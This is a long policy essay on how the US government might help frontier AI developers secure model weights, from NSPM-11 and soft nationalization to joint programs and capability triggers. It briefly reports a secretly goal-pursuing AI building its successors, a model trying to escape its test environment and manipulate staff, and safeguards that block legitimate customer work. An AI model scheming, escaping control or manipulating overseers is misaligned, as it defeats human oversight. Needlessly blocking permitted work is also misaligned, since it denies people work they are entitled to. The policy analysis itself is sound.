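Joint research is the fourth item, limited to work that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". Two candidates are confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and data while a chip is processing them, and a tamper-resistant module for storing and using weights. Both were among the workshop's ten most important projects but scored poorly on cost-effectiveness, a score that is lower for projects that are difficult or that many others are already working on. Difficulty can justify public funding, but the government has reason to spend its money elsewhere if many others are already doing the work.

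For this research, a company would have to reveal how its hardware and software fit together and perhaps how it builds its models. The partners would also have to decide whether to share the results with competitors. The government has good reason to want them shared, since it benefits most when every developer is secure, but the company that contributed its best engineers might object.

To protect a data center, officials would need its floor plans, a list of its suppliers and permission to inspect its equipment. A developer that rents computing power could not provide all of this alone, because the cloud company controls the building. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that data centers have become more attractive targets during periods of international tension.

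NSPM-11 separately orders a plan for high-security computing facilities, but those are for the national security agencies. Gekker and colleagues suggest that companies could also use secure computing at the Energy Department and its national laboratories, which already protect nuclear materials. A company that moved its model weights there would get much better physical security, but the government would control the building.

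The final item, technical support like that given to defense contractors, has the clearest precedent. The NSA already offers many contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. The contractor has to list those systems and let the agency's service handle some of its traffic. Defense contractors also accept security requirements in their contracts, but section 4(c) sets none, so a developer could receive similar support without having to meet such requirements. A developer might also keep some help after a dispute, because NSPM-11 allows temporary exceptions for threat intelligence sharing when agencies have to end a company's contracts.

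### After the October deadline

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. In June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the result as a new partnership program due by October. Public accounts from the months around the deadline do not confirm that such a program had begun or identify which companies had joined.

The NSA was talking to developers. In late August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was discussing "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He named no companies and did not say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. As described, the talks concerned testing and the agency's own use of AI, so they were mainly about what the NSA could get from the companies, whereas section 4(c) was supposed to help the companies protect themselves.

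The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 mentions agreements that the Defense Department announced in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies. Those agreements put the companies' systems on the department's classified networks and are not about protecting the companies' own networks.

On October 4, the day after the deadline, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the project. Section 4(c) does not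 mention CISA either, although the agency has experience working with companies on cybersecurity.

The Force first met on October 15. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports Clayton's view that the meeting built on the voluntary accord companies had signed in September. It led to a study of AI risks and to committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable. Any of these could address model theft, but none seems to focus on it.

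The agencies may still have met their deadline. Section 4(c) does not require them to announce a partnership or report completion, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their weights. Some help probably existed without the memorandum, because the NSA had been running its AI Security Center since 2023. It is much harder to tell whether the memorandum added to that help. The work also depends on money from Congress, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand help.

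The government has been more open about enforcement. In October, the Attorney General created a task force to protect American AI from misuse and coordinate the Justice Department's civil and criminal cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The FBI is a member, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* notes. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI.

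A developer may therefore need help from a department that could later prosecute it. If it asks the FBI to look for a spy, it may worry about what else the agents will find. A red-team report could also become evidence if it lists weaknesses the developer failed to fix. The firewalls Hersman proposes for threat reports would have to cover security help too.

### Subsidies, permits and visibility

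Section 4(c) calls for willing companies but gives them little financial reason to adopt stronger security than they would choose themselves. Several bargains could give them that reason.

| Bargain | The government gives | The company gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Money or tax relief | Security at a level that someone verifies | May pay for measures the company would have bought anyway |
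| Purchases | Contracts for companies that reach a set security level | The same | The contracts may be too small to matter |
| Faster permits | Earlier construction of secure data centers | A secure design and regular inspections | Improves only new sites |
| Security for visibility | Intelligence, vetting and protection | Information about models it uses internally | Officials may not know what the company has left out |

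A subsidy directly addresses the gap between private and public benefit. Arnold describes federal spending on security as a "strategic co-investment" that would strengthen the leading companies financially. But the government has to guess how much each company would have spent on its own. In the earlier example, a company could ask for another $50 million by pretending that it would not buy even the first layer. Officials could reduce this problem by paying only for measures that few companies adopt voluntarily, such as those for SL5.

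Government purchases are a weaker incentive. The Defense Department's $200 million contracts would not cover the cost of the third layer in the example, even if they were pure profit.

Faster permits could be worth more to a company than a cash subsidy and cost the government less. If opening a data center one month earlier were worth $100 million to the company in the example, opening it six months earlier would be worth $600 million, slightly more than the $570 million subsidy. The timing also suits security, because a company needs a permit before it builds, when it can still choose components and plan for physical isolation.

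Faster permits give nearby residents less time to object. Data centers have met opposition over their electricity use and effect on utility bills, according to Hindustan Times. President Trump supports expanding data centers rapidly. If every data center gets a quick permit, the government can't use quick permits to reward secure ones.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, raises the possibility of governments helping AI companies with security in exchange for visibility into internal deployment. Internal deployment means that only the company that developed an AI system can use it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, especially to automate AI research. Some systems may never reach the public.

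The report focuses on two dangers. A system that secretly pursues its own goals could help build its successors unnoticed, and a company could gain enormous power while outsiders did not know how capable its systems were. Stix and colleagues therefore want companies to describe a system's abilities, evaluations and safety measures to cleared staff and relevant government agencies before using the system internally. In return, the government could offer energy resources and better security.

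They mention the exchange only briefly, but it makes sense. An agency cannot protect a model it doesn't know about, and a company's newest internal model is probably the one a foreign state most wants to steal. The exchange would also cover the period before an ordinary government review begins, when some accidents have already happened.

Verification would be difficult because a company could describe most of its internal models and leave out the one it considered most sensitive. Officials might notice a large training run in the company's computing records, but a modified version of an older model would be easier to hide. The company would worry that an agency told about a model for security purposes might ask to use it. Kosiba's interest in "all the models" makes that a reasonable concern. An agreement would need to specify who could read the descriptions and for what purpose.

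Governments could also require a minimum level of security from every frontier developer. Gekker and colleagues list this option because it prevents companies from gaining an advantage over competitors by spending less on security. The requirements could cover SL3 and eventually SL4, which companies can reach with private money. Public funds could then go mainly to SL5, where companies depend on the government. This division seems better than subsidizing every level, although it needs a law and reliable auditors.

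### Objections

Stricter vetting could cost companies some of their foreign researchers. The formal clearance system is largely closed to them, and espionage cases involving foreign employees will tempt officials to treat nationality as a warning sign. But vetting would also flag innocent people, as in the vetting example, and a researcher who lost access might take the same skills to a competitor abroad. The damage would be smaller if companies vetted only the people who handle weights and other highly sensitive material. Gekker and colleagues, who favor more vetting, warn that overly strict rules could make companies less attractive to talented people.

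Security can also slow research. Engineers who work on an isolated network cannot easily move data, install software or ask a colleague elsewhere to look at a problem. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign rival, a theft would erase the lead, and strict security would delay the company by one month. If the chance of theft without the extra security is 50 percent, the expected lead is three months. Strict security would shorten the lead to five months, so it would increase the expected lead only if it brought the chance of theft below 40 percent. If the original chance was 10 percent, even perfect security would reduce the expected lead from 5.4 months to 5.

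That calculation includes only the company's lead, not the harm a stolen model could do to other people. That harm may justify security measures that hurt the company's competitive position. The underinvestment problem therefore applies to time as well as money.

Security help may also favor large companies. Section 4(c) concerns the most advanced American AI, so the government would help companies that are already ahead. A large developer can hire security officers and build separate facilities, but a smaller one may have to pay outside specialists. If governments make high security a condition of selling models, the cost could keep new competitors out. Shared secure facilities would reduce this problem if small developers could rent space in them on equal terms. Companies that publish their weights would gain less from security help, though they still have unreleased models and data centers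 to protect.

The most serious objection is that governments could protect a company's secrets without protecting the public. A developer could keep out every foreign spy and still release a dangerous model or lose control of one it was using internally. Secrecy can make such dangers harder to see. Arnold, who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, would nevertheless treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, which would make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the models were safe. Axios found that the administration's early AI directives focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader safety.

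Some security measures protect the public directly. Isolated networks, close monitoring and strict limits on access make it harder for a thief to steal a model and for an AI agent to attack outside systems. Gekker and colleagues say that most work on stopping attackers from directing an AI system against its host's computers would also help if the system attacked on its own. But officials cannot learn from these controls whether the company itself is using a model recklessly. A government that pays for SL5 security could reasonably require a description of each powerful model before the company starts using it internally, because public money would be helping to keep that model secret.

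## Joint programs, resident staff and government direction

In the upper three tiers, a company shows officials its reports, models or defenses but keeps running its own projects. In joint work, the two sides build something together, and under government direction, officials make some of the company's decisions. A company can easily move from joint work to government direction. For example, it might start by running its model on a government supercomputer and later give an official the power to veto its next release.

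### The national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which maintain the country's nuclear weapons, already work with frontier developers. They hold decades of scientific records, and their supercomputers can produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions or the aging of materials. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a loop in which a model suggests an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it, and the results help train the next model. Developers are interested in this data because they are running short of good training data on the internet.

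Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Sandia researchers are developing AI tools to detect threats to nuclear command and control. In 2025 Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million, available through 2026, for the laboratories and industry to build what the law calls "transformational artificial intelligence models". That is less than a single $200 million Defense Department contract, so developers probably value the laboratories' data and machines more than the money.

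President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to bring this kind of work into one program. The Energy Department is responsible for connecting the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a shared platform for AI-assisted research. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The mission is meant to speed up science, and the order gives the government no control over the developers' own models, although it compares the mission to the Manhattan Project.

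Joint work gives spies more ways in. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of the related research is done on more open ones. CSIS warns that a foreign service trying to steal a company's model there could appear to be scouting nuclear systems. The United States might then respond much more harshly than it would to ordinary commercial espionage. That prospect could deter some attackers, but it would make a misunderstanding more dangerous.

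Attackers may also avoid the laboratories and go after partners with weaker security. Suppose each partner has a 2 percent chance per year of a breach that exposes shared data, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach in a year is just under 10 percent with five partners and about 38 percent with 24. CSIS recommends verifying everyone who uses the shared data and keeping the most sensitive material inside the laboratories. This would limit the damage from a breach but also exclude some researchers who could use that material.

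### Borrowing experts

Joint work also needs people who can move between companies and government. NSPM-11 ordered a reserve of outside AI talent, an idea that Winter and Bullock also support. The reserve's usefulness will depend largely on hiring law. Before the memorandum came out, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) examined that law in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the government could bring in outside experts within days of an AI emergency. The study found that three existing routes came closest to making this possible.

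| Route | Who can join | Who pays | What they can do | Time to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, after at least 90 days there | Negotiable. The home institution can pay everything | Most work except supervising federal employees, for two years and possibly two more | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year |
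| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company employees | The government, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or the home employer if the expert waives government pay | Only work that regular employees do not do | Possibly fast, though internal reviews can slow it |
| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, but often includes company employees | The government | A broad range of work, sometimes for only 30 to 130 days a year | Usually weeks or months |

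The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is attractive to agencies because it can let them borrow an expert at no cost. But it excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, so no frontier developer can lend staff this way. Agencies can also use the Act to send federal employees to other institutions, such as universities, but CAISI could not use it to place a scientist at OpenAI.

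The exclusion makes sense because a company that pays an official's salary may expect something in return, especially if the official is evaluating its models. But the rule is inconsistent, because an expert appointed as a consultant can waive government pay and keep a company salary. LawAI suggests either opening the exchange scheme to companies, with safeguards against undue influence, or creating a new hiring route for AI emergencies.

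Company shares are a harder problem than salaries. Many AI researchers hold stock or options, which can create a conflict of interest when they work on government decisions about AI. Few would sell their holdings for a three-week job. The government can designate short-term staff as Special Government Employees, who face looser conflict rules, or hire them as contractors, to whom the rules apply differently. Either choice makes recruitment easier but increases the risk of bias.

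Security clearances take even longer than hiring. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest levels can take more than a year. LawAI therefore wants reservists to go through vetting and train together before any emergency, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

Even a well-prepared reserve would have trouble if the emergency involved a member's employer. Suppose the reserve has 100 people, 15 from each of four developers and 40 from universities and nonprofits, and a thief steals one developer's newest model. The 15 reservists who know that model best work for the company whose conduct officials need to examine, and the company needs them too. The 45 from rival developers would learn a competitor's secrets. The other 40 would have neither problem but may know the least about how the model works. A reserve like this would be most useful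 in emergencies that don't center on one company, such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals.

### Officials inside the company

Resident government staff would reverse the direction of these exchanges by working inside companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can see problems that a written report might omit. A resident official at a frontier developer could attend safety meetings, read test results and learn which models the company uses internally. Unlike the private assessors that OpenAI has agreed to admit, this official would work for the government.

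An official who spends years with the same engineers may start to see things their way. The commission rotates its inspectors partly to prevent this, but an AI agency would find rotation harder, since it would have few qualified people and each would need time to learn a company's systems. The official's powers matter more than the length of the posting, because an official who can stop a training run shares control of it, while the company keeps the decision if the official can only report a danger.

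A joint management committee would share control openly. The War Industries Board, which coordinated American production in the First World War, is a distant precedent. Suppose a developer's committee has three officials who want to delay a new model and three executives who want to release it. The officials can block the release if it requires a majority, but the executives can proceed if a majority is needed to delay it. A company negotiating such a committee should therefore worry about the rule for ties as much as the number of seats.

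A seat on the board of directors gives the government a say in more of the business, because directors also vote on budgets, mergers and the choice of chief executive. The other directors could outvote a single government member, but their decisions would no longer surprise the government. The member would also owe duties to the company. If she learned at a confidential meeting that a model was dangerous, those duties might conflict with her obligation to warn officials, unless the law or the agreement had already settled the matter.

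Approval of executives may be the most intrusive of these measures, even if officials never attend a meeting, because an executive whose job depends on an agency has a reason to anticipate what it wants. When the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, it replaced their chief executives. Both companies were close to collapse and in a weak position to object. A profitable AI developer would have more reason to resist and better lawyers to help it do so.

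### Soft nationalization

All of these measures appear in the literature on soft nationalization. The 2024 paper that proposed the term predicts that the US government will increase its control over frontier developers by combining policy levers as its security concerns grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. The paper does not recommend this course. Some of its thirteen groups of levers are mild, such as reporting rules, while others would restrict researchers' travel, require permits for advanced chips or make one federal agency the only distributor of powerful models.

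They thought full nationalization unlikely partly because American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI. It would also be extremely difficult, because companies such as Google and Microsoft were worth more than a trillion dollars each and had built their AI research into the rest of their businesses. Finally, the government could probably get most of what it wanted through milder measures. This last reason is the most persuasive, because it would still apply if officials lost faith in markets.

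One objection is that the term covers too much. Most industries sell to the government and undergo inspections without being called nationalized. If every contract counts as a step toward nationalization, almost any event will seem to confirm the prediction. Looking at which means of influence the government has used is more informative.

| Lever | Earlier American example | Use with frontier developers by late 2026 |
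|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Inspections of nuclear plants | CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409 |
| Joint research | Human Genome Project | Work with the national laboratories |
| Limits on customers | Export licenses for weapons | Government-approved partners for GPT-5.6 |
| Limits on release | Moratorium on some virus research | Temporary restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos |
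| Resident officials | Nuclear plant inspectors | No publicly known case |
| Joint management committee | War Industries Board | No publicly known case |
| Board seats or approval of executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | No publicly known case |
| Part ownership | General Motors, 2009 | Discussed by the president |
| Full takeover | Conrail, 1976 | None |

The prediction has held up fairly well in outline, since official influence has grown without a takeover, though not steadily. The Biden administration's mandatory reporting rules came early and ended in January 2025. The government also seems to have skipped measures that would put officials inside a company's management. In 2026 it went straight to deciding who could use certain models, which requires fewer staff and can take effect within days.

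The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It also expects cloud companies to become something like regulators, because they run the computers and may notice a problem before officials do. Amazon's reported role in the Fable 5 affair fits this view. A developer could therefore have good relations with federal agencies and still lose control of a release after its cloud provider reported a problem.

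Full nationalization remains under discussion. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

### Three designs for a deep partnership

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) try to design a deep partnership in advance. The partnership would work out what hostile states and terrorists could do with the most advanced AI, and develop defenses. Private companies would do most of the work because governments cannot match their money and staff. Zelikow and Cuéllar's co-authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND.

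Zelikow and his co-authors would have civilian bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI lead, with help from intelligence and defense agencies. They start with Britain because its institute already works with the American one. They would not automatically add the other Five Eyes countries, since that alliance grew out of signals intelligence needs. Companies would get long contracts that depend less on annual budgets, protection for their data centers, and faster permits for a few urgent projects. In return, they could not use this support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

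Zelikow and colleagues say the partnership should not rely heavily on nationalization or "blunt coercion", but they would base it on the Defense Production Act, which they believe lets the president make companies take part. They read one section generously, because that part of the Act mainly concerns loans and purchases. Another part, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, is a firmer basis for compelling companies. They suggest it could even support an exclusive claim on advanced chips. Their design has no terms for a company that wants to leave.

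In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. He bases this on the F-35 fighter program, in which allied countries share the cost and get different levels of access according to their contributions. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

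The partners would begin with a pilot project. They would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If this went well, they would decide every year or two whether to build a larger cluster. Later, the remaining private and national projects would join, and the partnership might exchange monitoring information with rivals such as China. American agencies would run security at the clusters. The US government would make the final decisions after consulting the other partners, who could withdraw.

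Belfield compares this allied plan with purely private and purely national projects on seven qualities. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and they depend on his assumption that having more decision-makers would make a reckless choice less likely, even though the American government would keep the final say.

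The right to withdraw would become much less valuable in the fourth phase. Belfield would still allow private frontier projects, but manufacturers might sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, for a period. Suppose each new generation of chips cuts the cost of a training run by 60 percent. A run that costs the partnership $10 billion would cost an outsider using the previous generation $25 billion. A developer could still leave, but few investors would pay the difference. Allied governments would have more bargaining power. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes machines essential for producing advanced chips.

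*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has already centralized the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this should happen and asks how to make such a project less dangerous.

Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a model with substantially more computing power, or to use a new model for sensitive internal research. Irreversible decisions would need more than a simple majority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is one precedent for appointments: the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no party can hold more than three seats. The safety board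 can only make recommendations about the Energy Department's weapons facilities, whereas the AI board could block a decision.

Even junior technical staff could interrupt a training run. An engineer who saw a model trying to escape its test environment would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the run. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. The board would have the final say on restarting, after reviewing evidence that the model was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line.

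A saboteur could misuse the same power, so she also considers letting staff request a pause but not order one. That would protect better against infiltrators but be slower in an emergency. The president could also order an immediate halt, for example if a rival state's alarm at American progress led to a diplomatic crisis.

| | Zelikow and colleagues | Belfield | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
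| Ownership | Companies remain private | Governments and companies jointly fund the clusters | Government project that may not need to own the companies |
| Control | Civilian institutes lead | The US government decides after consulting partners | An expert board approves dangerous steps, and the president can order a halt |
| Security | Government vetting, counterintelligence and defense of data centers | US agencies guard clusters on American soil | Data centers with no outside network connection |
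| Membership | The United States, Britain and a few companies at first | The United States, allied democracies and leading AI, chip and cloud companies | One American project, probably with staff from existing developers |
| Way out | No stated terms | Partners can withdraw, but may lose access to the best chips | The project can pause, but companies have no stated exit |

The designs would expose a company to very different risks. Zelikow's partnership would take some of its staff and computing power, but the company could keep building its own products. It might put the security work in a separate subsidiary, though this would make the business more complicated. Belfield's plan could eventually absorb the company's most important work. The project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would already have absorbed that work, so her way out protects the public from a dangerous model rather than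 the company from the government.

All three raise the same legal uncertainty. Belfield thinks the Defense Production Act is better suited to prioritizing government orders than to running a company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading might allow the government to monopolize computing power, but experts disagree about whether it could do so without Congress or the courts. Officials could avoid that dispute if companies joined willingly, which is one reason Belfield wants companies to be able to profit from the project.

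### China's control without ownership

China shows how far a government can direct AI companies without buying them. The Cairo Review points to official policy that supports private business alongside the state sector, which a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed. The official phrase "self-reliant and controllable" refers to reducing dependence on foreign technology and keeping important systems under national authority. The state has final authority over military AI. None of this requires it to own every developer. Officials also influence registration, computing power and state purchases, so founders can have little freedom to refuse a request even if they keep all their shares.

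This system can hold back China's best developers, which depend on talented engineers, contact with foreign researchers and room to try unusual ideas. The Cairo Review argues that a developer with plenty of state computing power could still fall behind if its managers spent their time satisfying officials. Beijing can compel companies to cooperate more easily than Washington can, but it cannot compel them to come up with good ideas. Slogans in policy documents are weak evidence of how officials behave when a developer refuses to cooperate.

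American companies can sue the government, lobby Congress and complain to the press, protections that Chinese companies mostly lack. But some of the two countries' methods are becoming similar, since American developers also agree to requests that no law requires, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The Cairo Review expects some foreign customers to switch to open models, particularly Chinese ones, if they decide that Washington may cut off their access without warning.

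### When a company can no longer refuse

A company can no longer refuse a government's demands once the government controls something the company cannot operate without, is willing to withhold it, and leaves the company no timely alternative. Contracts rarely give the government that much power in this industry. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue loses 1 percent of its sales if it loses a $200 million contract. An official order that stops all its sales for 18 days costs it about $1 billion, which is painful but survivable. If it cannot buy the next generation of chips, it may never train another frontier model.

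Many defense contractors are in a different position. A fighter aircraft manufacturer, for example, may have only one domestic customer, which it cannot risk offending. The Cairo Review predicts that frontier developers will become more like these contractors, privately owned but heavily dependent on the state. Developers' large commercial market should give them more independence, but it is little help if officials can stop a product from reaching it.

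Lawsuits offer some protection, since a judge can issue an emergency order. But an 18-day restriction would probably end before a court reached a final decision, so a company could win its case and still miss the launch. Moving abroad would take even longer, and a company with its staff and data centers in the United States would remain subject to American law while it moved.

Ownership is a poor guide to how much control a government has over a company. When the US government acquired its stake in Intel in 2025, it took no seat on the board. It could hold a similar stake in an AI developer and have no say over the next model. It owned no part of Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5. A government that formally takes over a company generally has to compensate the owners, and the public knows whom to blame if something goes wrong. If officials instead just make their expectations clear, the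 government avoids paying compensation, and officials and the company can blame each other for the results.

A developer's ability to refuse also affects how both sides behave before any dispute. If the developer cannot leave, officials can ask for more and offer less in return. They may also hear about fewer problems, since a developer that cannot reject the government's response has a stronger reason to hide them.

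A company's power to refuse could also protect safety. A government racing a foreign rival might want a company to remove a safeguard, an issue that also arose in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, or to continue a training run that the company's engineers consider dangerous. If the company can no longer refuse, somebody else needs that power. The expert board and the engineer's right to stop a run would partly replace it, but only if the president and project leaders could not dismiss people for using those powers. Congress would therefore have to protect the board members' jobs as well as give them a vote.

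## What triggers a change of tier and who decides

A company has the most bargaining power before a crisis, while it can still refuse what a government asks. That is also the best time to agree on triggers, the events or measurements that start a review or move the company to another tier. Without agreed triggers, officials have to improvise, as they did when they restricted Fable 5.

### The parts of a trigger

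A trigger has seven parts. The table shows how OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, handles each part for cyberattacks.

| Part | Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What evidence counts? | Automated tests, with expert assessments where needed |
| Threshold | How much is enough? | "High" if the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
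| Measurer | Who runs the tests? | OpenAI, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Decision-maker | Who rules on the result? | An internal safety group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |
| Speed | By when? | Before release for High, and during development for Critical |
| Consequence | What follows? | For High, safeguards before release. For Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
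| Expiry | When does it end or loosen? | OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not move a company between government tiers, but a government agreement would need the same parts, defined more precisely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the standard for High "super vague", because safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company can use a vague rule that it interprets itself, but two parties with different interests would argue about what the rule meant just when they needed to act.

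A more precise clause might work as in this invented example. If a model completes 60 percent of an agreed set of tasks in CAISI's tests, the developer and CAISI meet within five days. Unless they agree within ten days that the result is wrong, the developer moves the model to an isolated network and the NSA starts providing security help. The arrangement ends after 180 days unless a named official renews it and gives written reasons.

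"Unless they agree" is the most important part of that clause because it determines what happens if the two sides can't agree. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar default for emergencies inside the company. When the company's monitoring system produces a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under the opposite default, the activity would continue while staff were still unsure.

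A fully automatic trigger is fast and hard to manipulate, but a faulty test can cause serious disruption. Leaving everything to judgment avoids this problem but lets both sides delay. A reasonable compromise is to make the review and a few minor precautions automatic, and to have a named official decide on more disruptive steps, such as limiting a release, by a deadline.

### Four kinds of evidence

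Agreements could use at least four kinds of trigger, and each needs a different response.

| Trigger | Who usually knows first | How it can fail | A sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The developer | The test is too easy or misses what users later discover | More testing and better protection for that model |
| An incident | The developer or the victim | The harm has already happened | A pause, and checks on similar systems at other companies |
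| Evidence of foreign theft | An intelligence agency or the developer | The evidence is secret or uncertain | Security help for every likely target |
| Automation of AI research | The developer | The acceleration becomes clear only afterward | Closer reporting on internal models and more safety work |

A serious attempt to steal a model's weights should trigger a stricter tier even if it fails, because nobody can get copied weights back. But the evidence of an attempt may come from a secret source, so the developer might have to accept the stricter tier without seeing the reason. An agreement could let one of the company's cleared employees examine the evidence, or let the government only offer help, not impose the tier, when it cannot share any evidence. After a successful theft, some controls lose much of their purpose. For example, keeping a stolen model away from American hospitals would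 not stop the foreign intelligence service that already has it, though it might still keep the model from criminals.

Automation of AI research is the hardest trigger to define. The worry is that AI systems will do most of the work of building their successors, so that capabilities improve faster than anyone can test them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing this development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined their argument in an August report and found support for the claim that automation is advancing, but much less evidence about how much it would speed up AI progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration.

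OpenAI's framework defines the Critical level for AI self-improvement in two ways. One is a superhuman AI research scientist, which would be an early sign. The other is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. The second is easier to check but comes very late, because a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would already have produced about three new generations of models.

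Earlier signs exist, but only the companies can see most of them. The Institute wants developers to publish how often people review AI's work, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A change in several of these figures at once could serve as a trigger. No single figure would be enough, since a company might reduce human review simply because its checking software had improved.

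### How capability triggers have performed

OpenAI has applied both of its risk levels, High and Critical, to cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. On August 7, after several days of tests on Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed that level 25 days later, on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), about seven months after it released the first High model.

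The trigger led OpenAI to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned the new safeguards might also stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

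On paper, however, the 2025 rule was stricter, because it called for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead let work on Astra continue where the work met the new security rules, and it announced the Critical finding in the same post where it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. This may have been consistent with the rule, since OpenAI was writing its new requirements during those weeks. But OpenAI wrote the trigger, ran the tests, chose the remedy and decided it was enough, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the trigger had worked or the company had softened it.

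The tests were also reaching their limits. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model may have seen test material in training (known as contamination), so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts try the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. This was sensible, but it is difficult to specify in an agreement how experts will judge a future model.

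A common measure of general progress has the same problem. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete in about half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. A government that set a threshold at 40 hours would therefore be relying on measurements that METR considered unreliable.

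In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor the model reliably. The proposal followed an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked developers to agree on shared measures, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

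Unlike an exam, perplexity does not run out of questions. But Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

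### What an incident trigger would have changed

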